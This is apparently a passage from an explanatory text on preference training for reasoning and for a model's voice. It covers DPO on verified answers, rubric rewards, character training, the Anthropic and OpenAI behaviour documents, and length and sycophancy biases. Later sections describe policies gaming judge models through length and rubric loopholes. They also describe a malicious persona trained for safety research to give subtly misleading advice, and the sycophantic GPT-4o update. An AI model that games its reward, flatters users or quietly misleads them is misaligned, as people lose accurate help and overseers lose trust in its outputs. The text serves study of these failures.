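Mathematics is nevertheless an obvious candidate, since checking a solution to an equation is usually easier than finding one, and the verifier needs no training. Voice is another, since labellers can often compare replies they could not have written. If the theory is right, reinforcement learning should help with both, though they differ in how far a developer can trust the reward.

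### DPO on checked answers

Preference training can also work well for reasoning if the pairs come from a verifier. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained Llama 2 70B Chat on the roughly 7,500 problems in GSM8K's training set. In each round:

1. The model wrote 30 solutions to every problem.
2. A program compared each final answer with the correct one.
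3. The team paired correct solutions with wrong ones, making up to 10 pairs per problem and 55,000 to 60,000 in total.
4. The model trained on these pairs, then wrote the solutions for the next round and served as its reference policy.

The loss was DPO's plus the SFT term used against likelihood displacement, here averaged over the length of the chosen solution. With β at 0.1 and the SFT term's weight α at 1, the team's settings for GSM8K, the loss for the running worked example is 0.55 + 1.30 = 1.85. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K's test set:

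| Training | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on human-written solutions | 63.5% |
| SFT on the model's own correct solutions | 65.2% |
| Plain DPO, one round | 61.8% |
| DPO with the SFT term, one round | 73.1% |
| Two rounds | 78.0% |
| Three rounds | 81.1% |
| Four rounds | 81.6% |

The method also raised accuracy on MATH from 12.5% to 20.8%, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 77.8% to 86.7%.

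Part of the gain came from generating new solutions each round. A second round raised GSM8K accuracy to 78.0%, while making twice as many pairs from the first round's solutions raised it only to 74.8%. But each round added less than the one before, probably because the problems stayed the same. For the last two rounds, the team made sampling more random, hoping to still get enough wrong solutions to form pairs.

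Without the SFT term, DPO scored 11 points lower on the same pairs, and the probability of the correct solutions fell during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that plain DPO can teach a model to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones without teaching it to write the correct ones. However, *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) found that the SFT term helped only when supervised fine-tuning had left the model substantially undertrained. Otherwise it made the model's replies less varied and lowered its scores. Three rounds of a multi-turn version of DPO brought a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model to 83.9% on GSM8K and 51.2% on MATH.

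Newer evidence also favours learning from wrong solutions. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with six offline losses. DPO reached 93.5% on GSM8K, while the others scored 87% to 88%. On the 2026 AIME, DPO scored 30% and the others 3% to 10%. Supervised fine-tuning and two variants that filter solutions or weight them by reward changed the network's weights in almost the same direction, while DPO changed them in a very different direction.

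### Learning from models weaker than the student

Those mathematics pairs all relied on correct answers, but useful pairs can come from much weaker supervision. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that the difference in quality between two replies can teach a model even if neither reply is better than the model's own. They started from the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3. For each prompt, a small model wrote the chosen reply and an even smaller one from the same family wrote the rejected reply. They did not check the answers or judge the replies, because they assumed the larger model's reply would usually be better.

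| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model's own GSM8K score | Tülu 3's GSM8K score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 76.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 66.2% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 75.7% | 81.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 77.7% | 83.4% |
| Tülu 3's own preference data | – | 84.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning on the same replies lowered the score to 70.3% with those from Llama 3B and to 46.4% with those from Llama 1B, close to each small model's own score.

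The best of the cheap datasets averaged 63.4 over 11 benchmarks, slightly above the 63.0 for Tülu 3's own data, which used much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o labels. SimPO also worked on the same cheap pairs, averaging 62.4.

Geng and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which each classifier is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and more accurate classifiers point closer to the ideal direction. The cosine of the angle between a teacher's direction and the ideal is 0.59 for a teacher that is right 70% of the time and 0.31 for one that is right 60% of the time. Subtracting the weaker teacher's direction from the stronger one's leaves a component of 0.28 towards the ideal. The teachers' errors point in other directions, and with enough dimensions they rarely reinforce the student's errors. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers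 would improve a student that is already right 80% of the time.

The GSM8K result with Qwen 1.5B is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis, because that model scored 10 points below the student. The student also improved on MATH, from 31.2% to between 39.9% and 42.6%, but this is weaker evidence because all three models that wrote the chosen replies had already scored higher than the student, with Qwen 3B at 63.1%. Part of the MATH improvement may have come from the student learning to write out its steps more often, since in some DPO pairs the chosen reply worked through the problem and the rejected one gave only an answer.

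A quality gap between the chosen and rejected replies does not guarantee that DPO will improve the student model. The student got worse when a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen replies and a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Both replies were much better than the student's own, and DPO lowered the probability of both.

A model can also learn unwanted differences from preference pairs. Qwen 3B was easier than Qwen 1.5B to talk into unsafe replies. When the student was trained with Qwen 3B's replies as the chosen ones, its average score for resisting such attempts fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on Tülu 3's own preference data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the difference between the two Qwen models explains only part of the fall.

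In *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) list such pairs among the changes that made DPO work for Olmo 3, a later model from the Allen Institute for AI.

### Why style has no natural verifier

Mathematics problems, like questions of style, allow many acceptable replies. The valid solutions to a problem may be worded in dozens of ways, but they all end in the same answer, so a verifier can check that answer and ignore the rest. A reassuring reply to a nervous user has no part that a verifier could extract and compare in this way.

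Programs can measure some features of style, such as length or the number of headings. The difficulty is deciding how much of each feature is right. Geng and colleagues show the problem in an experiment with bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold sections when a prompt asked for some. The team then trained it on replies with only two or three:

| Training | Average number of bold sections |
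|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on replies with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections in both replies | 6.1 |

After learning to prefer three sections to two, a model put nearly every word in bold. Its preference pairs rewarded more formatting without setting a limit. The missing limit matters less for correctness, because an answer cannot be too correct, but a reply can easily have too many headings or too much warmth. A verifier could reward exactly three sections, but three may suit a manual and be wrong for a letter of condolence. Human judgement is useful here because a labeller can consider the whole reply in context.

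### The reward matters more than the loss

The split between reasoning and voice training therefore depends more on the source of the reward than on the loss. DPO greatly improved performance in mathematics when its preference pairs were based on answer correctness, but DPO and SimPO often lowered GSM8K scores when the pairs were based on general chat preferences. Lanchantin and colleagues found online DPO and GRPO similarly effective, both in mathematics with a verifier and in chat with a reward model.

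The loss still matters once the developer has chosen a reward. Pang and colleagues gained 11 points by adding an SFT term to the loss. Some useful labels need neither a verifier nor a judge. Delta learning labelled replies by the size of the model that wrote them, which probably worked because larger models are right more often. Model size is a weaker guide to voice, because a developer may not want the larger model's habits.

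### Turning written criteria into a reward

Many tasks fall between these two cases. Medical advice can be wrong, but it has too many acceptable wordings for a program to match against a stored answer. A rubric reward breaks the judgement into a list of criteria, and a judge model marks each reply against them.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in medicine and science, with about 20,000 prompts in each. A language model read each question and its reference answer, then wrote a rubric averaging 7.5 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 replies to each prompt, GPT-4o-mini marked them, and GRPO updated the policy.

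The team turned the marks into a reward in two ways. In the *explicit* version, the judge decides separately whether a reply meets each criterion, and the software computes

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

A verifier is a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check. In the *implicit* version of rubric scoring, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the reply one score from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1.

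One prompt is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150 because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The table shows how two invented replies score under the paper's rubric and its explicit weights. Reply A carefully calculates the full dose and recommends giving all of it, while reply B recommends the safe dose with less working.

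| Criterion | Category | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only partially at first | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation step by step | Important | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | Yes | No |
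| Says the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Total** | | **5.3** | **2.7** | **3.6** |

Reply B, the safer one, scores 3.6/5.3 = 0.68, but the dangerous reply A still scores 2.7/5.3 = 0.51. If a third reply scored 0.20, the group's average would be 0.46, so GRPO would make the dangerous reply more likely. Under the instructions for writing medical rubrics, a reply that misses an essential point is invalid, but the weighted sum deducts only a fifth of the marks. A judge using the implicit version could give reply A a very low mark. This may be one reason why the implicit version did best overall in the paper's tests.

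### What rubrics added

The main medical test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. In one comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 of its prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
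| Judge sees a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge sees a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Judge sees a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer improved the score by about as much as giving it a rubric written without the reference. Rubrics written from the reference did better than either, and about as well as rubrics written by people. A fixed list of general criteria, such as accuracy and concision, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. The category labels seemed to matter little, since a policy trained without them scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% with them.

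HealthBench favours this method somewhat, because it also marks replies against rubrics. GPT-4o-mini judged replies in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may reflect what that model tends to score highly. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, is a more independent test. On GPQA-Diamond, the best rubric method beat plain marks from 1 to 10 by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

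Rubrics can also make a smaller judge usable. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the trained policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without them. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, rubrics made almost no difference, and the policy scored 25.0% with them and 24.9% without.

Later work combines rubrics with verifiers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which using verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematics, which a verifier would miss if the final answer was right. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) aims to use the gap between writing and judging in tasks that have no verifier. CriPO, the method in *Enhancing Rubric-based RL via Self-Distillation*, matched earlier rubric training in medicine and science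 with about half as many optimisation steps.

### Kimi K2's self-critique

The Chinese company Moonshot trained the writing of Kimi K2, its 2025 model, by having the model judge its own replies against rubrics. According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), Moonshot first fine-tuned K2 on a mixture of public and in-house preference data to make it a competent judge. One copy of K2 then wrote replies to a wide range of prompts, and another compared them in pairs against several rubrics.

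The core rubric covered clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity, according to a guide to the model by the cloud company DigitalOcean. A second set of rules banned habits such as opening with praise for the user. *Kimi K2*, a summary of Moonshot's technical report, adds that people wrote further rubrics for particular uses.

Moonshot also used verifiable tasks to keep improving the judge during training, so that what it learned from tasks with clear answers would carry over to those without them, as centron's *Kimi K2 Post-Training* explains. Moonshot still used preference data, but to teach K2 how to judge rather than to train its replies directly. One risk is that the copy of K2 that judges and the copy that replies may favour the same things. If K2 overvalues a certain turn of phrase, its judgements will tend to reinforce the habit unless a rubric forbids it.

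### How judges are gamed

Judge models often prefer longer replies. When Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o to relabel the Qwen pairs, the student's replies on AlpacaEval 2 were about 200 characters longer than with the original labels, which were based on model size. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the original labels, so changing about a fifth of them was enough to lengthen the replies.

Rubrics do not remove this bias and may add to it. Every criterion in the bicarbonate example rewards including something, so adding a relevant sentence can raise the score but never lower it. The team's instructions for writing rubrics suggest an optional criterion for concision where brevity matters. With the explicit weights, adding one would bring the total to 5.6. A policy that wrote too much would lose 0.3/5.6 = 0.05 but gain 0.7/5.6 = 0.125 for each extra important point it covered, so writing more would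 usually raise its score.

*Reward Engine* (2026) notes that model judges are also sensitive to the position and presentation of replies. When a judge compares two replies, developers can reduce the effect of position by running the comparison in both orders and discarding inconsistent verdicts. Presentation is harder to control because good layout can make a reply better.

A criterion also becomes less useful once the policy has learned to satisfy it. If all 16 replies in a group meet a criterion, each receives the same extra reward, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the average. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) addresses a similar problem in AI agents by having a model replace criteria that apply to nearly every run. The new criteria must describe behaviour that is common in successful runs and rare in failed ones. This works only if developers already know which runs succeeded,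 which they may not know when training for voice.

Changing the criteria during training makes scores from different stages hard to compare, and a new criterion may have its own loopholes. *Reward Engine* instead tests a reward on counterexamples before using it, accepts a repaired reward only if it still handles all the earlier cases, and keeps the reward fixed while it is in use. The tests can catch only the kinds of mistake that the counterexamples cover, so a policy may still find other mistakes during training.

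## Training a model's voice and character

Character training uses preference optimisation and supervised fine-tuning to give a model a particular personality. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, it uses existing algorithms but requires much closer control over the wording of the training data, for example by removing stock phrases such as "Certainly". Companies have trained models this way since at least 2024 but have published few details.

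In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first complete public recipe for character training, with code, data and models. They trained three small chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to adopt each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones. They aimed to change the manner of a reply more than its content. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama said it couldn't help. The sarcastic version also refused, but added that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger.

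### From a written character to preference pairs

The recipe starts with a *constitution*, a list of about ten first-person statements describing the character. One statement for the humorous persona begins, "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The team revised the wording after testing early models.

The next step is to collect prompts. Maiya and colleagues combined LIMA, a small public set of varied questions, with new prompts meant to bring out the character. They wrote several of these by hand for each statement and used Llama 3.3 70B to generate many more like them. With these targeted prompts, the models needed far fewer examples to learn a persona.

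Each prompt then gets two replies:

1. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, writes the chosen reply. Its system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) contains the constitution and tells it to stay in character.
2. The student, which is the model being trained, writes the rejected reply without any such instructions.

The training data leaves out the constitution, so the student learns to answer in character without being told to. As in delta learning, the label depends only on which model wrote each reply, so nobody has to judge the pairs. However, the student may also pick up unrelated differences between the replies, in length or layout.

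### DPO, then self-written transcripts

The first round of training uses DPO with β = 0.1, plus an SFT term on the chosen reply with a weight of 0.1. If the SFT term is averaged over the reply's length, the loss for the running example is 0.55 + 0.1 × 1.30 = 0.68. Maiya and colleagues also added a per-token KL penalty to stabilise training.

The second round is supervised fine-tuning on 12,000 transcripts that the DPO-trained model writes itself. In 10,000 of them, it responds to one of ten prompts about its character, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography. The Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote in its biography that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The other 2,000 are ten-turn conversations between two copies of the model, such as one in which two sarcastic copies had a detailed discussion of watching paint dry.

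These transcripts are meant to fill in details of the character that the constitution omits. The conversations varied much more than the answers, which helped keep the trained model from becoming repetitive. Shorter conversations were often uncreative, and longer ones were more likely to become too esoteric to follow.

The two rounds used about 6 million and 8 million tokens per persona. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one pass over all 14 million tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations. A data-centre GPU sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about half an hour, plus some time for the reference model, so preparing the data is most of the work.

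The order of the rounds may not be critical. *Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, an independent replication with five personas, put the self-reflection data first and DPO last, and also reported substantial improvements.

### Measuring character through choices

A model's description of its own personality is a poor guide to how it behaves. Maiya and colleagues therefore measured which traits each model showed in its replies. A system prompt named two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", from a list of about 150 and told the model to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered a real user's prompt, and a judge model decided which of the two traits the reply showed.

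The team treated the displayed trait as the winner of a match and used 25,000 such matches to calculate Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The expected chance that trait A beats trait B is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

The ratings use the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. Two traits with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a trait with a 200-point lead has a 76% chance. After each match, the winner gains points and the loser drops the same number, with larger changes for more surprising results. If "supportive" and "pedantic" both start at 1,000 and the largest possible change is 32 points, a win for "supportive" raises it to 1,016 and lowers "pedantic" to 984. Each trait took part in about 330 matches.

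The three models began with different traits. Llama tended to choose a colloquial manner, Qwen was more methodical and formal, and Gemma's top-rated trait was "anxious". The average correlation between their trait rankings was 0.44, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. After training with the "loving" constitution, it rose to 0.87. The ratings also spread out, which means each model chose more consistently.

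The measure could also distinguish similar characters. The "flourishing" constitution, which emphasises hard truths and the good of humanity, produced a more ethical and less flattering persona than the "loving" constitution, whose persona was gentler and more contemplative.

All three students learned from the same teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, so the agreement between them does not come from the constitution alone. GLM 4.5 Air was also the judge. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that relying on model judges may introduce bias and circularity, and recommend checking the results with human raters.

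They also found that training suppressed traits opposed to the desired ones, even though the constitutions described only desired behaviour. Some traits had to fall because Elo scores are relative. The better evidence is that, with the loving and flourishing constitutions, traits such as arrogance fell more than neutral ones.

### How firmly the character holds

A developer can also create a persona without training, by describing it in the system prompt or by *activation steering*, which adds a chosen pattern to the network's internal signals as it generates text. To compare these methods, Maiya and colleagues had models answer 500 prompts in character, then answer them again with an added instruction to drop any role-play. They tried eight such instructions. A small classifier, trained on the first set of replies, predicted which of the 11 personas had produced each reply in the second.

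Personas set by system prompts often disappeared, leaving a generic helpful assistant. Steering preserved personas much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. The trained personas were the most robust on average, and the second round of training made them more robust still.

The second round helped most when the first reply in a conversation was out of character. In this test, the original model answered a prompt, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model continued. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it labels every reply correctly, rose from 0.79 after DPO alone to 0.95 after both rounds for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen, and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma.

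Robustness is not always desirable. A prompted model that drops a persona when told to may simply be following the user's instructions, and some products need a voice that users can change.

Steered models also tended to overact. Asked about vaccines, the sarcastic steered Llama produced capital letters and long hyphenated strings, while the trained version stayed readable. The table shows how often a judge model found the fully trained model's replies more coherent than the alternative's:

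| Alternative | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| Activation steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |
| DPO round only | 77% | 75% | 88% |

For Gemma, the lead over a system prompt is only about one standard error, so a developer should try prompting before paying for training.

The trained voice may not carry over to other kinds of writing. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* reproduced the chat results, with a classifier recognising the personas at F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.95. When the same models wrote emails as agents using software tools, the scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.55. Part of the drop may be due to the classifier, which had learned to recognise personas from chat replies and may miss the same persona in an email.

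### Effects on other skills, and a malicious persona

Maiya and colleagues tested three of the personas on five standard benchmarks. The table shows the results for two of the models on three of those benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Model and persona | TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 45.9 | 59.2 | 67.4 |
| Llama, flourishing | 42.9 | 56.0 | 64.1 |
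| Llama, loving | 45.4 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama, malicious | 34.1 | 41.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen, original | 54.7 | 59.0 | 74.1 |
| Qwen, flourishing | 47.9 | 61.3 | 74.2 |
| Qwen, loving | 47.4 | 60.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen, malicious | 35.6 | 52.7 | 73.5 |

The team concludes that character training has little or no effect on general abilities unless the persona calls for it. That is broadly right for the two benign personas, but Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell by about 7 points with both, roughly four times the standard error of the difference. All five benchmarks compare the probabilities a model gives to the available options rather than requiring it to write out a solution, so the results do not rule out the kind of loss on GSM8K that chat preference training caused in earlier experiments.

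The team trained the malicious persona with the same procedure but a different constitution, which called for advice that seems helpful but misleads. The teacher wrote subtly wrong answers to ordinary questions, and these became the chosen replies. The loss does not distinguish a good character from a bad one, and general benchmarks may not either, since the malicious Qwen's MMLU score was almost unchanged. The team built this persona for safety research and restricted access to it.

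### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024) describes a similar process for Claude 3, the first Claude model with character training. Researchers wrote a list of traits, favouring broad ones such as curiosity over specific opinions. Claude then wrote messages relevant to a trait, produced several replies to each, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the character. Anthropic trained a preference model on these rankings. The data included no human feedback, but researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

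Anthropic did not name an algorithm, but the next step was probably reinforcement learning, because a preference model scores replies. The open recipe instead uses DPO and a separate teacher. *Character training induces motivation clarification* applied the open recipe's DPO stage to GPT-4.1. It treats that stage as representative of Anthropic's method but notes that the exact details are unknown.

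The newsletter Big Technology reports instead that Anthropic asks people to write both the messages and the ideal replies. The two accounts may describe different models or stages of training.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier list of separate principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* states that the company uses the document at several stages of training. Claude uses it to generate four kinds of data:

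- material that helps a model learn and understand the constitution
- conversations in which the constitution might be relevant
- replies that fit its values
- rankings of possible replies

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith give two main reasons for relying more on judgement and explained principles than on strict rules. They consider Claude capable enough to use its own judgement, as an experienced professional would. They also expect unexplained rules to generalise less well, because narrow training can have broad effects. Their example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a user discusses emotions. A model trained to follow this rule even when doing so doesn't help the user might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user.

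Anthropic has not said how much of each kind of data it uses or which losses it trains with. A commenter on *Listing the virtues from Claude’s constitution* guesses that the constitution is introduced during mid-training, a stage between general text prediction and chat training. Researchers at Anthropic have experimented with a similar approach, training a base model on synthetic stories and documents about Claude before fine-tuning it on chat transcripts, but these experiments do not establish how the company trained any released model.

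### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version, in which a section called "Be approachable" set out a warm, empathetic default style and another covered formatting.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, including honesty and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version retires most of the detailed style guidance and lets style adapt to what people prefer. Some defaults remain, such as approaching questions objectively and taking a side only when explicitly asked. Users have also had some direct control over voice through ChatGPT's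 preset personalities, including one called "Nerdy".

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the revision also drops whole sections on loving humanity and being curious, which are matters of character rather than style. Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between the Spec, which emphasises principles of action, and Anthropic's constitution, which emphasises character.

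OpenAI also measures how well its models follow the Spec, including its guidance on personality and tone. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures combine all kinds of behaviour, so they do not show how well any model follows the guidance on voice.

OpenAI has disclosed less than Anthropic about how its document affects training. Newsroom America reports that the company is exploring new methods for teaching the five values and will share results later. Although OpenAI removed style rules from the Spec, it could still be training for style by learning users' tastes from preference data.

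### Choices for a smaller project

The open recipe is a good starting point for a small team, though evidence on preference training in general suggests a few changes.

**Pairs or single ratings.** Pairs are easy to make for a new voice, because a model can write one reply with the constitution and one without. If the student can already play the character when prompted, it makes sense to have it write both replies, because the pairs will contain fewer accidental differences than pairs from two models. If it can't, a stronger teacher is worth using. Single ratings suit a product that already collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which KTO can use directly.

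Pairs should also show how much of a trait is too much, or the model may exaggerate the trait, as happened with bold headings. A team that wants mild humour could include some pairs in which the rejected reply has no jokes and others in which it has too many. The team should also include pairs in every format the model will use, such as long conversations and emails, because the persona scores fell so much outside chat.

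DPO is a safer default than a reference-free loss for training voice, because the aim is to change the model's manner without changing its other abilities. LoRA avoids most of the extra memory that the reference policy would need, since switching off the added weights turns the policy back into the reference. SimPO is worth trying if the chosen and rejected replies differ greatly in length, but it needs a low learning rate and a check that the model's mathematics hasn't got worse.

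Training on offline preference pairs is simpler than training on fresh replies from the model, and may be enough for a distinctive voice. Fresh replies greatly improved chat scores in controlled comparisons, but they need a reward, such as a judge model's marks against the constitution, and the model being trained may over-optimise that reward. A compromise is to train on offline pairs, sample new replies from the resulting model, have people or a judge model compare them, and run DPO again. People's time is best used in this second round, where they can correct faults from the first.

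### Testing a voice with blind comparisons

The final judgement should come from people who don't know which model wrote which reply. A basic test works as follows:

1. Collect prompts that were not used in training, including ordinary requests where the character should barely show.
2. Generate one reply from the trained model and one from the original model with the constitution in its system prompt. This shows whether training achieved more than prompting.
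3. Remove model names, and randomise which reply appears first.
4. Ask separately which reply fits the written character better, which the rater would rather receive, and which is more accurate. Allow ties.

Asking raters separate questions matters because a reply can be in character and still be annoying or wrong. Recording reply lengths also helps show whether raters just prefer the longer reply.

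Small tests can detect only large differences. If people truly prefer the new voice 60% of the time, a test needs about 200 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At 55%, it needs nearly 800. Ten raters judging the same 20 prompts do not provide 200 independent comparisons. It is better to use many prompts, with one person judging most of them and two people judging the rest to measure agreement.

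An overall result near 50% can also hide a split between raters with opposite tastes. Comparing each rater's choices across many prompts will reveal the split. The developer may then do better to offer two voices than to train one compromise voice.

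## How voice training goes wrong and how to detect it

A blind comparison can miss some of the most common faults of voice training. Raters may prefer padded or flattering replies, and a verbal tic or a loss of variety becomes obvious only across many replies.

### Length and formatting

In preference data, chosen replies tend to be longer than rejected ones. The longer reply is sometimes better, since it may cover more of the question. But a reward model can learn to use length as a stand-in for quality, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) attributes the longer replies that follow PPO and DPO to this kind of pressure. Judge models also favour wordy replies, though not in exactly the same cases as people. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text can also raise a reward model's score.

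One sign of this bias is a score that changes when a model is simply told to write more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows their win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's normal replies:

| Model | Concise: raw / length-controlled | Normal: raw / length-controlled | Detailed: raw / length-controlled |
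|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 41.9 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 64.3 / 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 18.2 | 15.7 / 25.3 | 24.4 / 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 23.0 | 18.3 / 23.7 | 24.6 / 23.2 |

The length-controlled figures come from a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers the model's reply) = σ(model term + φ × tanh(d) + instruction term)

Here d is the difference in length between the two replies, divided by the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. The instruction term accounts for differences in task difficulty. Setting d to 0 and averaging over all the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

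Suppose the model term is −0.5, φ is 1, the instruction term is 0 and the model's reply is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The predicted win rate is σ(−0.5 + 0.76) = 57%. If the replies were the same length, it would be σ(−0.5) = 38%.

Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The correction doesn't remove every effect of style. GPT-4 Turbo still lost 8 points when it had to be concise, which could reflect missing content or leftover bias. The regression also doesn't account for headings and bold text, though developers could add terms for them.

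Length bias is harder to correct in the reward than in the test. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two remedies, balancing lengths in the training data and giving the reward model a separate output for length. Both made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer reply. Reducing the reward for length may also push training towards other features, most likely sycophancy and a confident tone.

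*BiasReducer* (2026) describes a useful test for reward models. The test uses Chatbot Arena votes in which the user preferred the shorter reply, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length will get these pairs wrong.

### Sycophancy in preference data

Sycophancy is agreement or praise that the user's claim or work does not merit. It includes dropping a correct answer because the user objects. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then used a regression to predict people's choices from those features. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on unseen pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter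 reward model.

No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, but truthfulness helped too.

The team also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The bias is probably smaller than the 95% figure suggests, because each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts while the bare corrections gave no details.

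Even a modest bias can grow during training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, using the best-policy formula from which DPO is derived. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and agreement scores 0.5 higher than correction. With β at 0.5, the best policy agrees 40% of the time, and with β at 0.1 it agrees 97% of the time. If correction scored 0.5 higher instead, the same training would reduce agreement to 8% or less.

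On 30% to 40% of prompts that contained a user's mistake, public reward models gave responses that agreed with the mistake a higher average score than responses that didn't. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made a model more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false claim. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 would keep agreement at 20%. They prove that such a penalty can prevent an increase in agreement with the smallest possible change to the trained policy, but they did not test it in training. The penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, and the policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

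### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

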